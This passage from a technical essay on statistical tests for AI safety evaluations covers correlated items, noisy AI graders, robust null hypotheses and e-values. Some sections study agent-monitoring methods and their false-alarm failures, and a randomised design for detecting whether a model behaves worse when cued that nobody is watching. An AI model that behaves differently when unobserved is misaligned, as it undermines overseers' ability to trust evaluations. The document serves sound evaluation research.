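The repair is harder when the variants sometimes disagree. An evaluator might count a template as failed if any of its variants fails, but a tolerable model then has more than a 5% chance of failing each template. With a correlation of 0.74, that chance is 7.4%, and the five-template rule has a false-alarm rate of 8.4%. To keep the 5% target, the evaluator must either set a new tolerable rate for whole templates or score only one variant of each, chosen at random before the test. Scoring one variant makes the binomial formula correct again if the templates are independent, but it loses any information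 the other variants could have added.

When every item shares the same cause, there are no separate templates to count. If the evaluator knew that the shared correlation was 0.1, an alarm at five or more failures would have a size of 4.95%, so close to the target that a draw would be pointless. But the size depends on a correlation that nobody knows exactly. It would be 2.8% if the correlation were 0.05 and 7.1% if it were 0.2. (The tolerable rate can be uncertain too, which is a separate problem.)

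### Estimating the correlation

Evaluators of AI models have borrowed most of their methods for dependent items from the social sciences. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) popularised one of these methods by recommending clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups, such as several about the same passage. For every pair of questions in a group, the calculation multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average score, then adds up the products. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group at once, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Anthropic reported in its summary of the work that clustered standard errors on popular evaluations could be more than three times as large as ordinary ones.

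Clustered standard errors need many groups, which small safety tests don't have. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations in which success rates varied between groups of questions around the model's overall rate. Clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, as did methods that ignored the groups. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups with a beta-binomial distribution had the right coverage at every sample size. The clustered formula, like the ordinary one, gives a standard error of zero when the model fails no items.

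A Bayesian model handles small samples better because it starts with assumptions about how much groups differ. With only five templates, its results depend heavily on those assumptions. As with the simpler intervals, good average coverage doesn't guarantee the false-alarm rate at a particular failure rate.

Qiu estimates the correlation from other data, such as a pilot test or earlier models' results on the same benchmark. A common alternative is to resample whole groups from the test itself. This produced intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one project, because a test that draws on a single project contains no information about how projects differ. When Qiu widened the ordinary intervals using a correlation from separate data, coverage on the tests with repeated sources rose to between 93% and 98%.

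The correction worked less well when Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. On ten templates, the widened intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time. Google DeepMind's hacking challenges used a similar scoring rule. The correlation also varied between systems, with most values for the programming systems between 0.007 and 0.073, so a figure from an earlier model is only a rough guide to the next.

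Government institutes have proposed more complete models. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed HiBayES, a Bayesian framework for nested results, with repeated runs grouped within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains. Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, which give each question its own difficulty and estimate the variation between questions separately from the variation between runs of the same question. They applied the method to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. When its assumptions held, it produced narrower intervals than simple averages.

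These models can only estimate the joint null distribution that the Neyman-Pearson lemma needs, and they require results for each item, labelled by template, grader and run. The correlations measured so far come mostly from tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and correlations in tests of harmful requests could be quite different. Kaur reviewed nine public reports by leading AI developers, and none gave the information about dependence that a reader would need to interpret its harm rates.

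## When the null hypothesis is not fixed

The tie probability of 0.572 comes from the binomial distribution for 20 items and a failure rate of exactly 5%. Evaluators often can't specify the null distribution this exactly. The acceptable rate may be a range, or an estimate taken from another model. The grader may make mistakes, and the standard may change after the results are known. Some of these problems don't affect the Neyman-Pearson guarantee, but others invalidate it, even when the items are independent, as they are in all the calculations here.

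### A range of acceptable rates

In the running example, "acceptably safe" means any failure rate up to 5%, so the null hypothesis covers a range of distributions. The randomised rule is still the most powerful. Safer models set off fewer alarms, so if the rule keeps false alarms within the 5% ceiling for a model that fails exactly 5% of the time, it also does so for every safer model. Any rival rule must meet the same ceiling at that failure rate, where the Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that it can't have more power. The Karlin-Rubin theorem extends this result to any test in which a higher count always favours a higher failure rate over a lower one.

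The false-alarm rate is exactly 5% only at the boundary of the null hypothesis. The randomised rule flags a model with a 2% failure rate 0.43% of the time and a model with a 1% failure rate 0.06% of the time. These lower rates do not reduce the test's power against unacceptable models.

This can matter to an institute that pools many results to estimate what share of its models are acceptable. Suppose it doubles the proportion of randomised p-values above one half. This works for models exactly at the 5% edge, because half their p-values are above one half. If every model has a 2% failure rate, 77% are, and the institute would estimate that 154% of its models were acceptable. Ochieng, Hoang and Dickhaus (2023), in *Multiple testing of composite null hypotheses for discrete data using randomized p-values*, reduce this bias with a second random draw. One version replaces any p-value of one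 half or more with a fresh random number and doubles any smaller p-value, which lowers the estimate to 112%. This method doesn't help in judging a single model, since it turns a p-value of 3% into 6%.

### A baseline taken from another model

Many evaluators would rather ask whether a new model is worse than the current one than whether it fails more than 5% of the time. The null hypothesis is then that the new model's failure rate is no higher than the old one's, whatever that is. Suppose each model attempts its own random sample of 20 items, and they fail five items in total. If both have the same failure rate *p*, the probability that *k* of the five failures belong to the new model is

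C(20, k) · C(20, 5 − k) · p⁵(1 − p)³⁵ / [C(40, 5) · p⁵(1 − p)³⁵]

The terms containing *p* cancel. Once the evaluator knows the total, the unknown failure rate no longer affects the calculation. The new model has all five failures with probability 2.36% and exactly four with probability 14.73%. At a 5% target, the evaluator should always raise the alarm at 5–0, and at 4–1 with probability

γ = (0.0500 − 0.0236) / 0.1473 = 0.18

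Without the random draw, this test is Fisher's exact test. Adding the draw gives Tocher's correction, which *Nearest Neighbor Methods for Testing Reflexivity and Species-Correspondence* (2014) lists among several variants of the test. At 4–1, the p-value is 17.1% with the observed result included and 2.4% without it. The target lies between these values, so the tester has to draw.

According to Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, the randomised version is the uniformly most powerful unbiased test. A test is unbiased if it is at least as likely to reject the null when it is false as when it is true. This optimality is weaker than in the running example, because a biased test could still do better against some pairs of failure rates. In their example, which compares one success in six with seven in nine at a 2.5% target, the test rejects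 with probability 70.3%, so two researchers who each drew a random number would disagree 41.7% of the time.

Conditioning on the total has a price in a short test. With 20 items per model and a total of four failures or fewer, the fixed version of Fisher's test can never raise an alarm, because even 4–0 has a probability of 5.3%. Two models with a 5% failure rate will usually have a total that low. The table shows the consequences:

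| Rule | False alarms if both rates are 5% | Power if the rates are 5% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's test, no draw | 0.10% | 21.3% |
| Fisher's test with Tocher's draw | 5.0% | 39.5% |
| Fisher's test, plus an alarm at 4–0 and 5–1 | 0.67% | 35.7% |
| Baseline known to be 5%, with a draw | 5.0% | 70.6% |

Tocher's random draw nearly doubles the power, but it also makes the rule raise an alarm 5% of the time when neither model fails anything, as Kadane's coin would. When both models have a 5% failure rate, about 98% of the false alarms depend on a draw.

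The rule that adds 4–0 and 5–1 recovers most of the power without a random draw. Its overall false-alarm rate stays below 5% whatever failure rate the two models share, although it is 9.1% when the models have exactly six failures between them. Statisticians call such a rule unconditional. In *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025) search for good unconditional rules by computer, treating the choice of outcomes as a knapsack problem. They maximise power averaged over all pairs of success rates, since no test is best for every pair. Their tests gain up to 35% in power over Fisher's.

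Some statisticians have doubted that this gain is real. Fay and Hunsberger recount Frank Yates's argument that the total gives almost no information about which group is worse, so a tester who knows the total should condition on it. He thought unconditional tests looked better mainly because people cared too much about hitting a fixed target rate. Most discussants of his paper agreed, including Barnard, who had invented the unconditional approach. On this view, an evaluator who sees 5–1 should worry about the 9.1%, though one who cares only about the error rate over many comparisons has no reason to.

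If both models are tested on the same 20 items, the calculation is different, because both may fail the same hard item. The evaluator looks only at the items on which the models' results differ. If there are five such items and the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be one that the new model failed or one that the old model failed. The new model fails all five with probability 3.1% and exactly four with probability 15.6%, so the tie probability is 0.12.

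### A grader that makes mistakes

Suppose an AI grader wrongly marks 2% of acceptable responses as failures but catches every real failure. A model with a true failure rate of 5% will then appear to fail more often:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%

*Noisy but Valid* gives the general formula. If *t* is the share of real failures that the grader catches and *f* is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly marks, then a true failure rate of *p* becomes an observed rate of *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*. An evaluator who keeps the original boundary count and tie probability gets these results:

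| Grader | Observed rate when *p* = 5% | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.6% |
| Wrongly marks 2% of acceptable responses | 6.9% | 10.9% | 76.0% |
| Overlooks 20% of real failures | 4.0% | 2.8% | 53.9% |

A 2% grading error more than doubles the false-alarm rate, because acceptable responses are much more common than real failures. An evaluator who knows the error rate can easily correct for it by setting the edge of the null at 6.9%. The boundary count is still three, but the tie probability drops from 0.572 to 0.044. This restores the false-alarm rate to 5%, and the power is 66.4%.

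The evaluator usually has to estimate the grader's error rate too. Suppose a person checks 100 acceptable responses and finds that the grader wrongly marked two as failures. The true error rate could easily be higher than 2%. A procedure by Berger and Boos, which Fay and Hunsberger describe, accounts for this by splitting the 5% false-alarm allowance. The evaluator might use one percentage point for an upper limit on the grader's error rate and the other four for the test. The 99% upper limit for two errors in 100 is 8.1%, so the observed failure rate could be as high as 12.7% under the null. The evaluator then always raises the alarm at six or more failures, and raises it at five with probability 0.09. If the grader's true error rate is 2%, the power is 27%, compared with 66% for an evaluator who knew that rate.

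*Noisy but Valid* calls this kind of loss the "Oracle Gap". The paper used a small set of human labels to estimate the AI grader's error rates, then moved the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. In one comparison, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the AI grader, every practical method had less power than a test that knew the grader's error rates. A test on the human labels alone did better unless the AI grader was accurate enough.

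For a 20-item evaluation, it is simpler for a person to grade the responses directly. Someone who has time to check 100 responses to calibrate the grader has time to grade all 20. Calibration is worthwhile when the grader has thousands of responses to label.

### A null known only within a range

The evaluator may also be unsure where the edge of the null lies. One expert might call a 5% failure rate tolerable while another would accept 7%, and the evaluator wants a guarantee that satisfies both. The randomised rule with a tie probability of 0.572 would fail a model at the 7% rate 11.2% of the time. The evaluator must therefore calibrate at 7%, where four or more failures occur 4.71% of the time and exactly three occur 11.39% of the time:

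γ = (0.0500 − 0.0471) / 0.1139 = 0.025

The randomised rule has a power of 59.4%. The pure rule, which raises the alarm at four or more failures, has a power of 58.9% and also satisfies both experts. Two percentage points of uncertainty about the acceptable rate have reduced the benefit of the draw from almost 12 percentage points to half a point. If the upper end of the range were 7.2%, even the pure rule would exceed the ceiling.

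Calibrating at 7% is an example of a general method. The evaluator lists the distributions allowed by the null and by the alternative, then looks for the pair, one from each list, that is hardest to tell apart. Statisticians call these the least favourable distributions. *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019) explains that the test has its highest false-alarm rate under the null distribution in this pair and its lowest power under the alternative. An ordinary Neyman-Pearson test between the two, with a random draw if necessary, then gives the best guaranteed power. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) describes the pair more simply as a null and an alternative that are "as similar as possible". In the running example, they are failure rates of 7% and 20%.

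Peter Huber introduced the method in 1965 for data that contain some bad observations. In his model, each observation has a probability of, say, 98% of coming from the expected distribution and 2% of coming from any other. For a pass/fail item, the worst case under the null is that every bad observation is a failure. This raises a tolerable model's observed failure rate from 5% to 0.98 × 5% + 2% = 6.9%, the same as with the faulty grader. The worst case under the alternative is that every bad observation is a pass, which lowers an unacceptable model's rate from 20% to 19.6%. A failure on one item is then 2.8 times as likely from an unacceptable model as from a tolerable one, instead of four times.

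According to *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Huber showed that the best test in this setting uses a clipped likelihood ratio, which limits how much any observation can count. Clipping would matter more if the evaluator scored each response for severity, because without it a single extreme score could outweigh the rest of the test, and that score might be a grading error.

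In 1973, Huber and Volker Strassen worked out when such a pair exists. For a set of possible distributions, let *v*(A) be the highest probability that any of them gives to an event A. Their condition is that

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

for all events A and B. *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, describes this as a sufficient condition and, in a certain sense, also a necessary one. It reduces the design of a robust test to finding one pair of distributions, and the pair does not depend on how the tester weighs the two kinds of error. A single pass/fail item always satisfies the condition, so the 7% and 20% rates remain the least favourable pair for a test of any length. They do so even if the failure rate varies from item to item within the permitted range.

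More complicated nulls can be much harder to handle. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* notes that a best robust test may not exist if the tester defines the range of distributions by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) notes that least favourable distributions are difficult to obtain in general, and finds them numerically from samples of data.

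Koning has since proved a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma that needs no such condition, provided the alternative is a single distribution. For any collection of null distributions and any target rate, a most powerful test exists. It compares the alternative with one distribution P*, raises the alarm if the likelihood ratio exceeds a cutoff, and may raise it with a probability between 0 and 1 if the ratio equals the cutoff. P* may be one of the original null distributions, but it can also be a mixture of them or a measure whose probabilities add up to less than 1.

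A small example from Koning's paper shows why mixtures are necessary. An experiment has two possible outcomes, *a* and *b*. The null contains one distribution that always gives *a* and another that always gives *b*, while the alternative gives each half the time. A test with a 5% ceiling can't raise the alarm more than 5% of the time after either outcome, so its power is 5% at best. The most powerful test is therefore Kadane's coin, which raises the alarm 5% of the time whatever the outcome. Neither null distribution leads to this test on its own, but an equal mixture of the two does, because the mixture is identical to the alternative and so every outcome is a tie.

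The lemma guarantees that the best test exists but gives no method for finding it. Koning points out that P* is unknown and changes with the alternative, which makes the calculation much harder than for a simple null. Extending the result to a range of alternatives is an open problem, and an evaluator faces such a range when the unacceptable failure rate is uncertain.

### Standards and items that change

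All these repairs assume that the evaluator fixes the null and the target before seeing the results. Suppose a developer publishes an alarm threshold of four failures but raises it to five whenever a model fails exactly four items. The real threshold is then five, which reduces the power from 58.9% to 37.0%. Nobody could detect this from one evaluation, because the developer would have a reason for the change each time.

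Anthropic had set thresholds for ruling out its automated-research capability level by benchmark alone. Claude Opus 4.5 had "roughly reached the pre-defined thresholds", so Anthropic also used a staff survey to make its decision. It judged the survey and its staff's impressions to be better evidence about long, open-ended work than the benchmarks, and it may have been right. But an error rate calculated for the benchmark thresholds would not apply to a decision that also relied on this other evidence.

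Leaked test items can change the null without anyone intending it. Suppose the items are hacking challenges, so a high count is a sign of danger, and a tolerable model can solve 5% of them. If its training data included the solutions to two of the 20 challenges, it starts with a count of two, and the randomised rule raises a false alarm 44% of the time. In a test of harmful requests, a leak makes alarms less likely. An unacceptable model that has learned to refuse five of the 20 requests sets off the alarm 49.5% of the time instead of 70.6%.

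Comparing each model only with its predecessor can let the accepted failure rate rise gradually. If a developer replaces a model that has a 5% failure rate with one that has a 6% rate, Tocher's version of Fisher's test with 20 items per model flags the change only about 6% of the time. The new model then becomes the reference for the next one. After ten such one-point increases, the failure rate would be 15%, and most of the comparisons would probably have flagged nothing. A developer can prevent this by keeping the original model as the reference, or by adding a fixed limit on the failure rate to the comparison.

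### The highest score over several snapshots

Developers often test several versions of a model during training. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested multiple snapshots, including some without safety training, and many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. Anthropic describes this approach as conservative.

Whether it is conservative again depends on the null. If the null is that the model lacks a dangerous capability, three snapshots give three chances of a false alarm. With the randomised rule, the overall false-alarm rate is 14.3% if the snapshots' results are independent. It can be as high as 15% if their false alarms never coincide, or as low as 5% if the snapshots always behave identically and share one random draw. The rate for real snapshots of one model probably lies between these extremes, since they share most of their training.

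The pure rule does better. With three independent snapshots, the highest count reaches four 4.7% of the time, so an alarm at four still meets the 5% ceiling. Choosing the highest score brings the false-alarm rate so close to the ceiling that the random draw can add very little, and the correct tie probability falls to 0.019.

If the null hypothesis is that the model has the capability, as in a rule-out evaluation, taking the highest score makes a wrongful clearance less likely. This suits most of Anthropic's evaluations. Reporting the snapshot with the fewest bad outcomes would be dangerous. If three independent snapshots each had a 20% failure rate, the randomised rule would flag the best of them only 37% of the time.

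### Choosing the target after seeing the data

An evaluator can also change the target false-alarm rate after seeing the results. After three failures, which give a p-value of 7.55%, they might decide that 8% would have been a reasonable ceiling all along and raise the alarm. Koning (2025), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, measures the distortion by dividing the real false-alarm rate by the level the tester claims. In his example, a researcher claims a 1% level whenever the p-value is 1% or lower, and otherwise uses 5%. Whenever the researcher claims 1%, the test rejects, so the false-alarm rate in those cases is 100%, or 100 times the claimed level. When the researcher uses 5%, the rate is about 4%, or 0.81 times the claimed level.

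Requiring the ratio to be at most 1 in every case would leave no useful tests, so Koning requires only that it average no more than 1. The researcher's procedure fails this requirement because its ratio is 100 in 1% of cases and 0.81 in the rest, which averages 1.8. Koning proves that a p-value allows a free choice of level in this sense exactly when its reciprocal is an e-value, the betting measure of evidence introduced earlier. Ramdas and Wang make a similar claim about decisions in general, which is that if the loss from an error depends on the data, any procedure that controls the expected loss must work by comparing e-values with thresholds.

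The running example shows how much freedom this gives. Suppose the evaluator claims a 5% level at four or more failures and an 8% level at three. The average ratio for a model at the edge of the null is

0.0159 / 0.05 + 0.0596 / 0.08 = 1.06

This is slightly too high. Replacing 8% with 8.7%, the level found earlier for three failures, brings the average down to exactly 1.

The evaluator still has to plan these claims in advance, and a stronger claim at one failure count means a weaker one at another. For example, an evaluator who claims the 1% level at five or more failures and the 5% level at four could claim only the 12.5% level at three.

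An e-value's guarantee holds even if the evaluator changes the target rate, but it depends on the null distribution as much as the original test did. If the failure rate at the edge of the null is really 7%, the e-value built from the randomised rule averages 2.2 instead of 1, and the guarantee fails.

### A null learned from data

Monitoring an AI agent is an extreme case, because the monitor has to learn the null distribution from examples. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, tested several ways to do this. A second model scores the agent's progress after each step of a task. The null hypothesis is that the agent will succeed, so a false alarm means flagging a task that would have succeeded. The researchers trained simple classifiers to estimate the likelihood ratio between failing and succeeding tasks, given the scores so far.

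If the ratio were exact, it would behave like a fair bet under the null. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a bet ever multiplies its starting stake by 1/α is at most α. A monitor could therefore raise the alarm as soon as the ratio reached 1/α, however many steps the task took. This rule leaves some of the false-alarm allowance unused, so one baseline in the study adds a random draw. If the task ends without an alarm, the monitor raises one with probability α times the final ratio.

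This randomised test kept its false-alarm rate below the target on MedQA, a set of medical questions, but not on HotpotQA, which tests reasoning across several documents, or on the mathematics problems in MATH. Sadhuka and colleagues think errors in the estimated ratios are the likely cause, because the guarantee holds only for exact ones. Their own method, E-valuator, uses the same estimated ratio but doesn't trust its theoretical threshold. It sets the threshold from a separate sample of successful tasks, with a margin for the size of that sample. For HotpotQA, with a target of 40%, the results were:

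| Method | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, threshold equal to the target | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, randomised test | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from data (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Raw scores, threshold from data | 12% | 36% |

The randomised test exceeded the limit by only one point here and caught more failing tasks than E-valuator, so a user who could tolerate a small overshoot might well prefer it. But it had no margin for error, just as the randomised rule in the running example has none when the grader is slightly wrong. E-valuator had six points less power but stayed nine points below the limit.

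With the researchers' settings and a 5% target, setting the threshold from data requires at least 116 successful tasks in the threshold sample. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm.

### Nulls created by random assignment

An evaluator can sometimes avoid estimating the null distribution by creating it through random assignment. Suppose the question is whether a model behaves worse when a prompt contains a certain cue, such as a hint that nobody is watching. The evaluator takes 40 harmful requests and adds the cue to 20 of them, chosen at random. The null hypothesis is that the cue makes no difference to the outcome of any request. Under this hypothesis, if the model fails five of the 40, it would have failed the same five whichever requests had the cue, and only the random choice determined how many of the five had it.

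The probabilities are the same as for the two models, 2.36% for 5–0 and 14.73% for 4–1, but they now require far weaker assumptions. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) shows that random assignment alone justifies Fisher's exact test. The items may differ in difficulty and their outcomes may be correlated, because neither affects which requests the evaluator picked. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) makes the same distinction. Fisher's test is a true randomisation test when the experimenter assigns the treatment at random, but only a "quasi-randomization test" that relies on a model of the data when two groups have separate binomial counts, as the two models do.

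Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, use random assignment to catch students who copy homework answers from an AI assistant. For each multiple-choice question, the teacher secretly picks a wrong answer at random. The researchers then alter the question's picture, too subtly for a student to notice, so that an AI assistant tends to give that answer. A student who copies throughout the assignment will match many of the secret answers.

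In its purest form, this design would need no knowledge of the student. If a question has three wrong answers and the secret one is chosen from them at random, an honest student who gets the question wrong has a one-in-three chance of picking it. An honest student who gets eight questions wrong would pick at least six secret answers 2.0% of the time and at least five 8.8% of the time. Random assignment fixes the null distribution but leaves it discrete, so a 5% target would still fall between two pass marks.

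Braun and colleagues kept only the questions on which the altered picture reliably misleads an assistant, and the secret answers to these questions could be unusually tempting to students as well. Instead of relying on the random choice alone, they therefore asked five researchers to estimate how often an honest student would choose each secret answer, and used the highest estimate. They also required a power of at least 95% and accepted whatever false-alarm rate resulted. Because each question has its own weight in the likelihood ratio, the possible scores are closely spaced, and the power for each assistant that the assignment was designed to catch came within 0.1 percentage points of 95% without a random draw.

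With 20 questions and three target assistants, the test would falsely flag fewer than eight honest students in 10,000. That figure depends heavily on the five researchers' estimates of how often an honest student would pick each secret answer. When Braun and colleagues assumed instead that this would happen half the time, the rate rose to about one in 50. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano, two assistants that the assignment was not designed to catch, keeping the power at 95% would require flagging about 26% of honest students. The researchers also list assumptions that the random choice can't guarantee. The assistants must not change after calibration, a student's answers must be independent of one another given how the student works, and the student must copy on a large part of the assignment.
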